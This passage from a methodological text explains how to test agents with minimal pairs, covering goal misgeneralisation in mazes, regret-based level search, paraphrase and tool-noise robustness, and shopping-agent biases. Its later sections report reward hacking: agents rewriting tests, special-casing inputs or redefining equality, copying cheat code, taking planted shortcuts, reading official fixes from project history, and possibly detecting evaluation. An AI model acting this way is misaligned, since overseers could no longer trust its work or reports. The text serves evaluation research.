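In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues gave a mouse that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This result shows that the mouse relied more on colour than on shape, but not that it was wrong, since nothing in its training determined which feature mattered.

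They also built a larger version of the key and door problem, in which an agent collects keys and gets a reward for each chest it opens. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

### Searching for revealing levels

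If only one level in 10,000 distinguishes the true goal from a proxy, random seeds will rarely find it. A search for the levels where the agent scores lowest is no solution, because, as Rutherford and colleagues point out, such searches often produce unsolvable levels. A search for high *regret* avoids this. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own:

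$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

An impossible level has zero regret because no policy does better than the agent, while a level where the agent ignores cheese it could have reached has high regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this idea in training. One method sampled levels at random, stored those with the highest regret and trained the agent on them. Another also made random changes to the stored levels. With few exceptions, both picked distinguishing levels far more often than chance would predict. When the second method could calculate regret exactly, it prevented goal misgeneralisation in all three maze games, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

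The search failed when no levels were distinguishing, because the random changes in the main experiments couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that could, the search succeeded even when it started with no distinguishing levels. Similarly, no search will reveal that an agent ignores the coin if the generator can't move the coin. Before searching, a tester should therefore list the features that are constant across the whole family and add parameters that vary them.

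#### When the best return is unknown

Most tasks are too complex for a tester to calculate the best return exactly. A common substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. But if the agent has never succeeded there, its estimated regret is zero, and the level looks the same as an impossible one. In the game with keys and chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in the revealing levels, and this estimate made the more flexible search worse than ordinary random training.

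Rutherford and colleagues examined two widely used estimates on 2,500 levels for a simulated robot that navigates with a laser sensor. One was slightly correlated with the robot's success rate, and the other varied so much that it often gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered. They proposed choosing levels by $p(1-p)$ instead, where $p$ is the success rate. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and training on such levels worked better than existing methods in several tasks. For testing, however, the score has a serious flaw, because it is zero on solvable levels where the agent always fails.

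A tester can also estimate regret by comparing the agent with other trained agents. Samvelyan did this to find weaknesses in TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups situations by the cell the ball is in. For each cell and each reference agent, it keeps the situation with the highest estimated regret and makes small changes to it to look for one with higher regret. Grouping by ball position prevents the search from returning many versions of the same failure. Like other comparisons between policies, this method misses mistakes that all the agents share.

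When an agent can't see everything, even exactly computed regret can be positive without the agent having made a mistake. As in the simulated homes, it may just happen to search the wrong room first. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that a search for high-regret levels can get stuck on levels where regret can't be reduced any further, so the agent stops learning even though it could still improve on other levels. A tester using such a search would get a list of levels that look like failures but where no agent with the same information could do better on average.

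### Averages that hide a failing region

An agent can have a high average success rate even if it fails on every level of one rare kind. Rutherford and colleagues therefore measure the *conditional value at risk*, the average success rate on the levels where the agent does worst. They generate 10,000 solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and select the worst $\alpha\%$ (for example, 1%). An agent that always succeeds on 99% of levels and always fails on the rest has an average success rate of 99%, but a success rate of zero on the worst 1%.

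The researchers run the agent again on the selected levels before calculating the result. Without this step, they could mistake bad luck for a weakness in the agent. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every level. After ten runs on each of 10,000 levels, its average success rate on the worst 100 would be about 58%, but new runs on those levels would average about 90%.

The worst levels may have nothing obvious in common, so the tester still has to find out what causes the failures. Varying one parameter over its whole range can help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze, kept the walls and the mouse's starting position, and put the cheese in 122 different places. Any two of these levels form a minimal pair. They coloured each cell by the agent's return when the cheese was there, which gave a map of where the mouse could and couldn't find it. Agents trained with more distinguishing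 levels, or with better search methods, succeeded for a larger share of positions. The maps cover only one maze and one trained agent per setting, so a tester would want to repeat them with other seeds.

### Environments written by language models

Until recently, programmers had to write each generator by hand. Language models can now write the environments, and a tester can ask for a new kind of variant in plain language. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a model write 24 games modelled on Atari and Procgen titles, as well as several variants, each as a single JavaScript file. They distinguish three kinds:

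- Parametric variants change numbers, such as gravity or the speed of a character.
- Structural variants change the world, for example by giving it a much larger map.
- Visual variants change only how the game looks. In one, an arctic game takes place in a jungle.

These categories don't guarantee minimal pairs. The parametric variant of Breakout has smaller bricks, three balls instead of one, and no replacement for a lost ball. If an agent does badly there, any of these changes could be the reason.

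A language model may also make changes that nobody asked for. Truong and colleagues check each game automatically by playing the same random actions in two copies and requiring identical images. This shows that the game is repeatable, but not that a jungle version follows the same rules as the arctic one. To test whether the rules match, a tester could play the same actions with the same seed in both versions and compare the underlying states, such as positions and scores, which should be identical at every step. Truong and colleagues trained new agents on each variant, so their results don't show how well an agent trained on the original would perform on the variants.

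*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides each environment into three layers of code, which makes it easier to keep the rules fixed. The first contains the rules, the second controls what the agent can observe, and the third turns observations into text or images. Language models wrote environments for 100 themes at an average cost of $4.12. Of these, 65 ran correctly, produced valid levels and passed a test of their rewards.

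That last test discards an environment if a weaker language model consistently outscores a stronger one, on the assumption that the environment's rewards are close to random. This removes some broken environments but may also remove ones that expose a real weakness in the stronger model. A tester looking for surprising failures should inspect these environments before discarding them.

AutoEnv also shows why separately generated environments are a poor substitute for minimal pairs. Some of its environments use misleading words, such as poison that restores health and water that reduces it. When Zhang and colleagues reversed only the wording of ordinary environments, performance fell by 68.8%. Yet seven language models scored higher on average in the environments originally written with misleading words (40.7%) than in those with ordinary wording (34.9%), probably because the misleading environments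 were simpler in other ways.

Despite the fall, it was reasonable for the models to trust the words at first, since an agent that has never seen the effects of poison has good reason to avoid it. A fairer test of whether an agent learns from experience would measure its choices after it has seen what poison and water do.

#### Tool environments with a known best result

Generated environments for language-model agents often consist of a written scenario and a set of tools, such as functions for checking stock or placing orders. It is hard to say what the best result would be in a scenario that a language model has made up. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, therefore start with a mathematical problem and solve it before generating anything else. A language model then turns the problem into a scenario with tools, using a passage from a real document for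 the setting. If $u$ is the agent's result, $u^*$ the best possible and $u_0$ that of a simple default policy, the score is

$$\frac{u-u_0}{u^*-u_0},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The problem and the document come from separate random choices, so a tester could create an invariance test by changing the document and keeping the problem. Changing one number within the same scenario would create a relevant edit, but the edited version would need a new solution and a check that the language model had not rewritten anything else.

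Shen and colleagues used the separation to present the same problems in three ways. Their starting model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored an average of 0.962 when it was given the whole problem in writing and could answer directly. It scored 0.231 when it had to act step by step with tools but was still given all the numbers, and 0.204 when it also had to find the numbers through the tools. Nearly all of the loss came from having to act over many steps rather than from missing information. A tester who compared only the first and third versions might have attributed the loss to the hidden numbers.

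### Memorised answers or harder levels

When an agent does worse on new variants, it may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. New seeds with the same parameters largely rule out the second explanation, because the average difficulty is the same. In CoinRun, the larger network solved 98.3% of new levels after training on an unlimited set of levels, so impossible levels can't explain why it solved only 66.6% after training on 100.

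New parameter values don't give this assurance. In a packing problem by Shen and colleagues, the starting model's score fell from 0.432 with 6 items over 5 periods to 0.085 with 11 items over 11 periods. Memorised levels can't explain the fall, because the model had not been trained on either size in this environment. The larger problem was harder for the starting model, but it could be learned. Copies trained separately on each size scored 0.843 on new environments of the smaller size and 0.946 on new environments of the larger size.

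As with the edited versions of Amidar, training a new agent on the changed variants shows what score is possible on them. If the new agent does well, the old one lacks something that training can supply, either a skill or the right goal. The old agent's runs can help to show which. Falling into pits suggests that it lacks a skill, while clearing every pit and running past the coin suggests that it has the wrong goal.

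## Paired tests of language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent that books flights or repairs software learns about its environment mostly through text, so a tester can often make an edit by changing a few words. Almost anything the agent reads can be edited:

| What the tester edits | Irrelevant edit | Relevant edit |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Reword the request | Change the travel date |
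| Tool description | Rename a tool but still explain what it does | State that the tool can no longer issue refunds |
| Tool output | Reorder the fields in a reply | Report that a flight is full |
| Web page | Swap the positions of two products | Lower the price of one |
| Record | Change the customer's phone number | Change the ticket class |
| Stated rules | Renumber the paragraphs | Forbid cancellations on the day of travel |

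*AgentRobustBench* (2026) sorts such edits by the part of the formal decision process they change. For example, rewording a tool description changes what the agent observes, while a timeout on the first tool call changes what happens after an action.

A tester can edit the environment itself or only what the agent sees of it. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* takes the second approach, using software that rewrites each page of a shopping website before the agent reads it. This works on sites whose code the tester can't change. But if the software changes a price on the product page and not in the shop's database, the agent may find the old price at the checkout. The experiments avoid most of this problem by ending each run as soon as the agent puts a product in its cart. In longer tasks, editing the database is safer because every tool then reports the same value.

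### Comparing end states

Runs of web and coding agents usually diverge too early for a tester to match their actions, so *ReliabilityBench* compares end states. It gives each task a *verifier* $v$, a short program that looks at the database before and after the run and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. If $S_0$ is the initial state, and $S_f$ and $S_f'$ are the end states after the original and the reworded request, the agent should satisfy

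$$v(S_f, S_0) = v(S_f', S_0).$$

The equation also holds if the agent fails both times, so the tester still has to report how often it succeeds.

A paired test can detect only the errors that its verifier checks for. One verifier in *ReliabilityBench* checks that a flight reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name, so an agent that also cancelled somebody else's flight would pass. For a stricter check, the tester can list every record that the run created, changed or deleted, leave out details that vary harmlessly, such as reservation numbers and timestamps, and compare the result with an expected list. If several outcomes are equally good, the tester needs an expected list for each.

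Code repositories need a different comparison, because two patches can repair the same fault with different code. Testers usually run automated tests on the finished repository. These tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to check, and an agent with access to the tests may change them.

Some side effects leave no trace in the end state. An agent might give a customer's address to a stranger, or change a booking without checking who is asking. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the whole run as well as its result. Rabanser and colleagues did this for *tau-bench*, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change bookings or issue refunds. A language model read the full record of each run and looked for unauthorized changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and customers who talked the agent out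 of following a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones, but the model judging the runs could have made mistakes.

### One booking in four versions

In an invented example, a database contains two direct flights from Lisbon to Oslo, A and B. On 12 May, A costs €180 and B costs €230. On 13 May, A costs €260 and B costs €210. The user asks the agent to book Ana Ruiz the cheapest direct flight on 12 May.

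The tester prepares three edited versions. The first is a rewording: "Please find the direct flight from Lisbon to Oslo that costs least on 12 May and book it for Ana Ruiz." The second changes the date to 13 May. The third adds the sentence "She is visiting her sister." Three agents might leave these bookings behind:

| Agent | Original | Reworded | 13 May | Sister mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
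| Compares prices | A, 12 May | A, 12 May | B, 13 May | A, 12 May |
| Books the first flight listed | A, 12 May | A, 12 May | A, 13 May | A, 12 May |
| Assumes a visit needs a return flight | A, 12 May | A, 12 May | B, 13 May | A, 12 May, plus a return flight |

Only the change of date reveals that the second agent doesn't compare prices, although it does respond to the edit by booking the new date. The third agent fails only when the request mentions the sister. A verifier that looks for a confirmed reservation on flight A would miss this failure, but a list of all changed records would include the unwanted return flight. The list would also show if an agent had held a seat on B while comparing prices and never released it.

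Testers need to word these edits carefully so that the task stays the same. "Ana Ruiz has to be in Oslo on 12 May" changes the task, because a flight on 11 May would also get her there. Adding "Her sister's wedding is at noon" makes the arrival time matter, so it isn't an irrelevant detail. One edit in *ReliabilityBench* replaces a date with "tomorrow", which keeps the meaning only if the tester fixes the date that the agent sees. The tester must also restore the database before each run, because an earlier run may have booked the last seat.

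### Success after rewording

*ReliabilityBench* applied edits like these to 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Light edits replaced words with synonyms, changed date formats or reordered the requirements. Medium edits could also paraphrase the request, add distracting information or include a correction partway through. The 1,280 runs covered two models, two agent designs and several kinds of tool failure. The success rate fell from 96.9% without edits to 88.1% with medium edits for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 95.0% to 88.8% for GPT-4o.

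These percentages are less precise than they look, because the 160 runs behind each one covered only 20 tasks. Each task contributed eight runs to each percentage, with two trials per setting. Gemini's successes fell from 155 to 141, and failing every run of just two tasks it had previously solved could account for the whole drop. The medium edits also combine paraphrasing, distractors and corrections, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. Newer models have superseded both models tested, so the result is more useful as an example of the method than as an estimate for current agents.

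#### Succeeding every time

A user who gives an agent the same kind of task every day needs it to work every time. *ReliabilityBench* measures this with $\text{pass}^k$, a score introduced with tau-bench. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds.)

Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, while another always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have an average success rate of 80%. Over four independent runs per task, the first has a $\text{pass}^4$ of $0.8^4 = 41\%$ and the second has 80%. The tester can estimate the score for a task from $n$ runs with $c$ successes as

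$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which is the share of all groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, $\text{pass}^2$ is $6/10$.

Small losses from rewording can become large over repeated use. *ReliabilityBench* found that rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from about 97% to about 88%. If every task had these success rates, the chance of ten successes in a row on the same task would fall from 73% to 28%. If the agent instead always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, the average chance would fall only from about 97% to about 88%. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires more than two runs per task.

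According to *ReliabilityBench*, the tau-bench experiments showed that agents with 60% success on a single run might be consistent across several trials only 25% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times and also wrote five paraphrases of it. Their tasks were 165 general research problems and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. A wrong key can spoil a pair because an agent that was right in both versions may be scored as failing both.

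Most models coped well with tool failures and changes to tool formats, but their sensitivity to paraphrasing varied considerably. The newest models were generally only slightly less sensitive to it. Agents also chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but often in a different order.

### Changes of form and losses of evidence

Edits that interfere with the information an agent needs cause larger drops. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on customer-service, everyday-service and search tasks. A language model wrote the noise, following instructions that the researchers had tuned to harm a reference agent, o3, as much as possible without making the task unsolvable. Some noise altered the user's messages, for example by making them ambiguous or contradictory. The rest made tools fail, leave out data or return wrong facts.

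The average drop was 20.8% of the original score. On the customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 81% of the time without noise, 72% with noisy users and 61% with noisy tools. For Qwen3-Max with reasoning, the figures were 87%, 78% and 56%. For most models that Wang and colleagues tested with noise at different stages of a run, noise in the middle hurt performance the most. They suggest that agents are more cautious early on and have fewer choices left to get wrong late in the run.

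The researchers tuned the noise to cause failures, so these drops don't measure how often ordinary noise would harm an agent. Many of the edits are also relevant to the task. A wrong fact from a tool, for example, makes the task harder even if it can still be solved. A lower score then shows that the agent didn't overcome the added difficulty, not that it reacted to something it should have ignored.

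*ToolRobustBench* makes this easier to see by editing one part of a single tool call at a time. Its 15,456 test cases cover seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini:

| What the tester changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Names and descriptions of tools | 91.8% |
| Wording of the request | 77.3% |
| Status messages and failures during the call | 68.8% |
| Content of the tool's reply | 45.5% |

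The models did worst when part of the evidence was missing from the reply, with a success rate of 14.2%. In a sample of those cases, a human annotator could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 of the mildest but only 7 of the 20 most severe. Many of the severe cases may therefore have had no answer to find, and counting those as failures overstates the models' weakness.

The benchmark also traces each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. To check one such diagnosis, the experimenters took 30 tasks with disguised tool names, of which GPT-5.4 mini had solved 21, and showed familiar names next to the disguised ones. The model then solved all 30. On another 30 tasks, with altered requests, most failures began with choosing the wrong tool. The model solved 21 of these both before and after it was told to reason more carefully about the tool's arguments. A repair can thus serve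 as a second minimal pair, which tests whether the diagnosis is correct.

#### Replies that are wrong but look normal

An agent can retry after an error message, but it may have no reason to doubt a normal-looking reply. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. In the edited version, the server reported success but returned a wrong count, for example because it had ignored one of the conditions. Seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of these runs, and three GPT-5.6 models did so in 70.2%.

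This kind of edit is realistic. Dip and colleagues found that 11 of 15 public research databases responded in this way to at least one plausible mistake, such as a misnamed filter. The agents could not have detected the fault from a single reply, but they could have detected it with a metamorphic relation, because the records that meet condition A must equal those that meet A and B plus those that meet A but not B. A fair verdict therefore depends on whether the agent's job includes checking its tools.

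### What shopping agents prefer

Many tasks have no single correct result. If a user asks for "a good stapler", a tester can't say which one the agent should buy, but can measure what changes its choice. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, 17 models chose between two products in more than 80,000 trials. The experimenters varied the order of the products and added short messages, or *nudges*, such as "This product is a best seller!" They also tested pairs with equal ratings, and then the same pairs with the displayed prices made equal too. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability of choosing a product:

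| | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudge, equal ratings | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano almost always took the product it saw first, so its choices carry almost no information about the products. This is clearly a failure, since order shouldn't matter. The other columns are harder to judge. A sensible shopper may well prefer a cheaper or better-rated product, and some nudges describe real advantages, such as free shipping. The 30 human participants reacted much less to ratings and prices than most models did, but their choices aren't necessarily correct.

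The last two columns give the cleanest comparison because they use the same products and differ only in the displayed prices. GPT-5 responded much more strongly to a nudge when neither product was cheaper. A nudge's effect depends on what else distinguishes the products, so a tester who measures it in one setting can't assume it is the same in others. The effect also depends on the instructions. It nearly disappeared when the experimenters told six of the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations.

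#### Eight products on a page

The mock shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* displayed its eight products in two rows of four. The experimenters generated 500 random versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, then fitted a *conditional logit* model, in which each product has a score $U$ and the agent chooses product $j$ with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}.$$

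The score is a sum of contributions from position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 and the second column adds 0.557, compared with the bottom right corner. If all eight products are identical, the model predicts that Claude will choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row 27% of the time.

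GPT-4.1 preferred the first column instead, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to prefer the right, so no position is best for every agent. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove the effect. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, a "Sponsored" label lowered the chance to between 8% and 9%, depending on the model, while an "Overall Pick" label raised it to between 20% and 43%.

Some of the tests have a right answer. In one, a product was rated 0.1 higher than seven otherwise identical products, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. The instructions didn't tell the model to prefer higher ratings, but the other products had no feature that could justify choosing them.

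Randomizing the order of the products keeps position from favouring one of them on average, but position can still affect the result. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how large a price difference would offset a seller's message, and averages over both orders because its agents tend to choose the first option. It notes that this average describes the agent's behaviour with balanced orders, not how strong the message would be if position had no effect. For example, the message can't change the choice of an agent that always takes the first option.

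### Tests that contradict the task

Coding tasks can show whether an agent follows instructions when a shortcut would earn a better score. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) edits the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. A *one-off* edit changes one expected value. For example, a function that should return 2 for a certain input passes only if it returns 3. A *conflicting* edit keeps the original test and adds one that requires a different result for the same input.

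The agent had instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests unchanged. An honest agent therefore passes the original tests and fails the edited ones, preferably after reporting the contradiction. An agent that passes an edited version must have taken a shortcut, so the tester can detect shortcuts without a judge or access to the agent's intentions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting versions when repairing real software, but only 2.9% of the one-off versions of shorter programming puzzles. Some agents rewrote the tests, while others wrote code that recognized a test's input and returned the expected value, counted calls to a function so that it could return two different outputs for the same input, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

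#### How wording changes the result

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 took shortcuts in 92% of cases under the loosest instruction and in 1% under one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The loosest instruction asked for code that met the specification and passed all tests, which was impossible, so passing the tests was arguably half of what the user wanted. But GPT-5 still took shortcuts more than 85% of the time when another version asked only for code that met the specification.

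Zhong and colleagues also gave agents a way to stop and ask for human help. On the conflicting software repairs, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%. An agent may therefore look less honest when it has to keep submitting until it runs out of attempts than when it is allowed to give up.

Newer models show a similar sensitivity. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 20,111 agents on tasks that each had one faulty test and a rule against exploiting it. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, agents working alone broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases. Agents working in a team without that sentence broke it in 4 of 68. The groups differ in both teamwork and wording, but the wording is the likelier cause, because agents working alone without the sentence broke the rule only 7% of the time in another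 experiment. The sentence describes how the work will be checked but leaves the rule in place, so it is an irrelevant edit.

Vaid also showed agents the same piece of cheating code from a teammate and changed only the information about it in the record. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the code's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the code, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

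#### Broken tests and optional shortcuts

These results depend on the edits being valid. Zhong and colleagues had a language model write the contradictory tests, then discarded any that either the original repair or an unchanged program could pass. This check misses tests that fail because they are broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that 54 of the 348 one-off software tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones had broken test files, some of which wouldn't compile. An agent that repairs such a file may only be fixing an obvious fault, so the later experiment left those tasks out.

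Contradictory tests are also unusual in that an honest agent can't pass them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses machine-learning tasks that can be solved honestly but contain a planted shortcut, such as test examples that also appear in the training data. Of the seven agents tested, Kimi K2.5 took the shortcut least often (20.8%) and Claude Opus 4.6 most often (76.1%). Adding a rule about valid methods lowered the average by only 6.2 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took the shortcut more often with the rule than without it. Language models had to judge whether each solution used a shortcut, whereas in *ImpossibleBench* a pass is enough to show that the agent took one.

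### Other reasons why two runs may differ

#### The model changed between runs

Many agents run on a company's servers, and the company may update the model during an experiment. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row. A tester who had run the original pages before the update and the edited pages afterwards might have wrongly attributed this switch to the edit.

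Alternating between the two versions of the task is the best protection against a model update during testing, because the update then affects both. The tester should also request a fixed version of the model where the company offers one, record which version was used, and repeat some unedited tasks at the end to check whether the results have shifted. Even a fixed version may give different answers, because server load can affect the calculations even at a temperature of zero, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

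#### The agent already had the answer

Public tasks and their solutions may be in a model's training data. An agent that has memorized the solution to the original task may do worse on a reworded version only because it fails to recall the solution from the new wording. A relevant edit helps detect this because it makes the memorized answer wrong. Better still, the tester can build both members of each pair from newly generated tasks with invented names, dates and prices.

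Agents may also find the answer during the test. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. On SWEBench Pro, a set of software repairs, they confirmed cheating on 73% of the tasks that Claude Fable 5 passed, 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. The agents most often got the answer from the project's saved history, which contained the official repair. The comparison between models is rough because the agents worked under different conditions and passed different tasks.

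Suppose a tester edits a repair task so that it needs a different solution but leaves the old one in the history. An agent that copies the old solution will fail, and the tester may conclude that the agent overlooked the edit. Deleting one copy of the solution isn't always enough. Luo and colleagues found that an agent could reach the same information by another route. After each fix, they replayed the known exploit, let agents attempt the task afresh and checked how those agents had succeeded.

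#### The agent suspected a test

An edit may also make a situation look more artificial. For instance, a model may treat a contradictory unit test as a trap. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record in Vaid's experiments could mean that it follows such rules everywhere, or it could be partly because the model detected that it was in an experiment.

As with unfamiliar edits to games, the tester can add a control edit that is equally odd but shouldn't matter, such as a harmless inconsistency in a comment. Starting from real requests and repositories also makes both versions look less like tests. If the agent writes out its reasoning, the tester can count how often it mentions being tested in each version. A large difference would suggest that suspicion, not the edited feature, may have changed the agent's behaviour. Equal counts are weaker evidence that suspicion had no effect, because an agent may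 suspect a test without writing it down. Dropping every run that mentions being tested doesn't solve the problem, since the remaining runs may no longer be comparable between versions.
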